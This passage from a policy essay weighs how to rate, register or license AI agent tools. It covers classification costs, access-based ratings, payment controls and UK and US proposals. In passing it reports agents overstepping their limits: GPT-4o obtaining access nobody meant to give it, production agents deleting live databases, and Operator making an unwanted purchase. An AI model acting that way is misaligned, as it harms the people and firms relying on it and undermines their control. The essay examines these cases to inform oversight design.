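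At 3,700 rulings a year, BIS would need 188 years to classify the tools in Cohere's count. Every month, developers would add enough new tools for more than three years' work. If an office had enough staff to keep up but still took 201 days to classify each tool, about 88,000 tools would be waiting at any time.

The cost would be large but not impossible. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025) lists $35.1 million for Export Administration, the branch that handles licences and classifications, in fiscal 2024. Dividing that by the 41,643 licence applications and classification requests of fiscal 2023 gives about $842 a case, or $586 million for all of Cohere's tools. This crude estimate overstates the cost per case by including the branch's work on rules and with other governments, but it leaves out the cost of reviewers in other departments.

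Shorter reviews would reduce the number of raters needed. At half an hour each, reviewing the 696,291 tools would take about 348,000 hours, or a year's work for 218 people at 1,600 hours each. GAO counted the same number of positions in Export Administration in fiscal 2024. New tools would need another 50 people, and a second rater for each tool would double both figures. Half an hour is barely enough to compare a tool's description with its code, and too short to test a remote server as well.

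Export control works at the scale of world trade because most goods never reach a licensing officer. Only 0.4% of US exports by value went out under a BIS licence in fiscal 2023. A tool scheme would also have to reserve expert attention for a small share of cases, which is feasible because a few tools account for most downloads. Stein looked at the two main public libraries from which developers install MCP servers. In one, the top 1% of servers (13 servers) accounted for 79% of downloads, and the top 10% accounted for 93%. In the other, the top 13 servers accounted for 43%, and the top 10% accounted for 75%.

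Servers with download figures offer about 11 tools each on average, so the top tenth of both libraries comes to roughly 2,900 tools. That is fewer than the classification requests BIS answers in a year. Experts could review those tools properly while developers classified the rest, with unreviewed tools treated cautiously by default. But popularity doesn't measure danger, so an obscure tool that controls industrial equipment may deserve more attention than a popular one that edits documents.

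Language models could do more of the classification work. *Evaluating LLM Capabilities for Commodity Classification*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes giving Claude Opus 4.8 sample export items to classify. The model combined rules from different parts of the regulations, converted units correctly and recognised an Nvidia product from a picture. In some questions, it also relied on hints that real applications might not contain. IAPS considers the results promising but wants a larger test with realistic documents.

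IAPS also argues that officials can't accept any errors and that checking a classification takes as much effort as making it, so having people review the model's answers would save no work. This objection is stronger for export licences than for tool ratings, because a registry can correct a wrong rating the next day and can check a random sample to estimate how often the model is wrong. But a person should probably still check the model's rating of a tool that can empty a bank account.

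### When agents write their own tools

AI systems already help to write most new tools. Stein found signs of AI help in 6% of new MCP servers in January 2025 and 62% in February 2026. The true share is probably higher, because Stein looked for traces in a project's history, such as a coding agent's name among the authors, and this method misses code that a developer copied from a chatbot. In a check of 197 projects, the method detected AI help in only 24 of the 85 whose documentation seemed to be mostly machine-written.

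These servers are still public, so a registry can list them. A more serious problem would be an agent that writes a tool for one task, uses it and deletes it. No developer would submit such a tool for rating, and it might exist for only a few seconds. Stein acknowledges that counting public tools will no longer be useful if agents build their own as needed.

The best reply is to rate what the agent can access. An agent may be able to write a payment program in seconds, but the program can't pay anybody without access to an account. It also needs a machine to run on, and a password to read a protected database. Somebody usually grants this access before the agent starts work, so a firm can list and rate it without knowing what programs the agent will write.

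Denton (2025) makes a version of this argument about money in *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?*, a post on a Bank of England staff blog that doesn't represent the Bank's policy. Denton argues that payments are a good point of control because they are measurable and most pass through a few institutions that can see and block them. His suggestions include registering the wallets that agents control, limiting how much agents spend or what they spend it on, and flagging unusual payments. Regulators could also prepare to cut agents off in high-risk situations, and could relax the rules if fears about agents proved exaggerated.

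An agent with a database password can destroy a company's records without spending anything, and Stein cites production agents that deleted live databases. Denton therefore goes too far in claiming that AI systems without financial access cannot act at a meaningful scale. Payment controls would need equivalents for accounts and machines, where there may be no intermediary like a bank.

Cryptocurrency is another difficulty, because an agent could hold a wallet and pay under a pseudonym. Denton answers that most economic activity still involves the regulated financial system, so authorities can monitor the points where people exchange cryptocurrency for ordinary money. This would catch many large purchases, but it wouldn't stop an agent from sending its user's cryptocurrency to a thief. Stein found a trend towards tools that let agents make cryptocurrency payments directly.

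An agent can also gain access that nobody meant to give it, as GPT-4o did in the login experiment. A rating based on access therefore has to include passwords and keys that the agent could find, as well as those in its settings.

### Proposals to monitor or register agents and tools

The UK has begun monitoring agent tools. Stein's work is part of a collaboration between the AI Security Institute, a government body, and the Bank of England. It included a trial with the UK's financial authorities that tracked payment tools as an early sign of how agents might use money. Public tools can give months of warning before AI companies add similar ones. An unofficial Google Calendar server appeared on GitHub in December 2024, while Anthropic added its own calendar tool in April 2025 and OpenAI in August.

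A count of payment tools shows what developers offer, but not how much money agents move. Stein suggests using the count to decide which companies to interview and what usage data to request, which seems sensible for an inexpensive but incomplete measure.

In April, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability told Parliament that its Financial Policy Committee had also asked for more work on agents in payments and financial markets (Breeden, 2026, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*). In a June speech, she said that existing frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and doubted that a person could realistically oversee every action (Breeden, 2026, *Agents of change*). The UK Treasury plans to consult on how payment regulation should adapt to agents.

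A proposed US law, the AI AGENT Act, would register agents instead of tools. It would create a registry of trusted agents at the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, according to a summary from the Office of Senator Warner (2026). Companies providing agents would certify that they meet duties on data use, privacy and cybersecurity, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Large online platforms would have to let registered agents act for their users. These duties could make an agent safer, but the firm using the office assistant couldn't decide from a certificate whether to give it run_shell.

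None of these proposals would require a licence for each tool. A US executive order of 2 June 2026 states that it doesn't authorise mandatory licensing of AI models. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, argues that the administration's other actions amount to a licensing system anyway. A voluntary register of tools could likewise become compulsory in practice if banks or insurers refused to deal with unregistered tools.

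### Cost, openness and concentration

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) lists eight EU laws that can already apply to agent developers at the same time, including the AI Act, the data protection rules and the Cyber Resilience Act, besides industry-specific rules. If a new office charged what BIS seems to spend on a case, reviewing an average server with 11 tools would cost over $9,000. A bank could afford that, but most hobbyists would stop publishing.

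A licence requirement could also make tools harder to inspect. Anyone can now publish an MCP server on GitHub, where others can read its code. Developers who wanted to avoid a licence might share their tools privately, where raters and government monitors couldn't see them. Developers of security tools would have particular reason to worry, because the first US rule on intrusion software would have covered many defensive products.

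The market is already concentrated. Registered companies published about 5% of the tools in Stein's collection, but their servers received 58% of the downloads. These companies could spread the cost of compliance over many more users than small rivals could.

Denton treats concentration in the payment system as an advantage because a few institutions can enforce a rule. But those institutions could also shut out a competitor's agent or a lawful customer they dislike. Breeden warns of "walled gardens" as AI firms and payment systems each develop their own protocols for agents. The US bill would address part of this problem by making large platforms admit registered agents, but it would also give the Federal Trade Commission a lot of power over which agents people can use.

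These are strong objections to licensing every tool. They apply much less to a public list of definitions that developers apply themselves, since using one takes little effort and doesn't prevent anyone from publishing. Registration is easiest to justify for accounts that let agents move large sums, because banks already have to identify their customers. A high threshold would spare most users the paperwork, but it would miss small unwanted purchases like the one OpenAI's Operator made.
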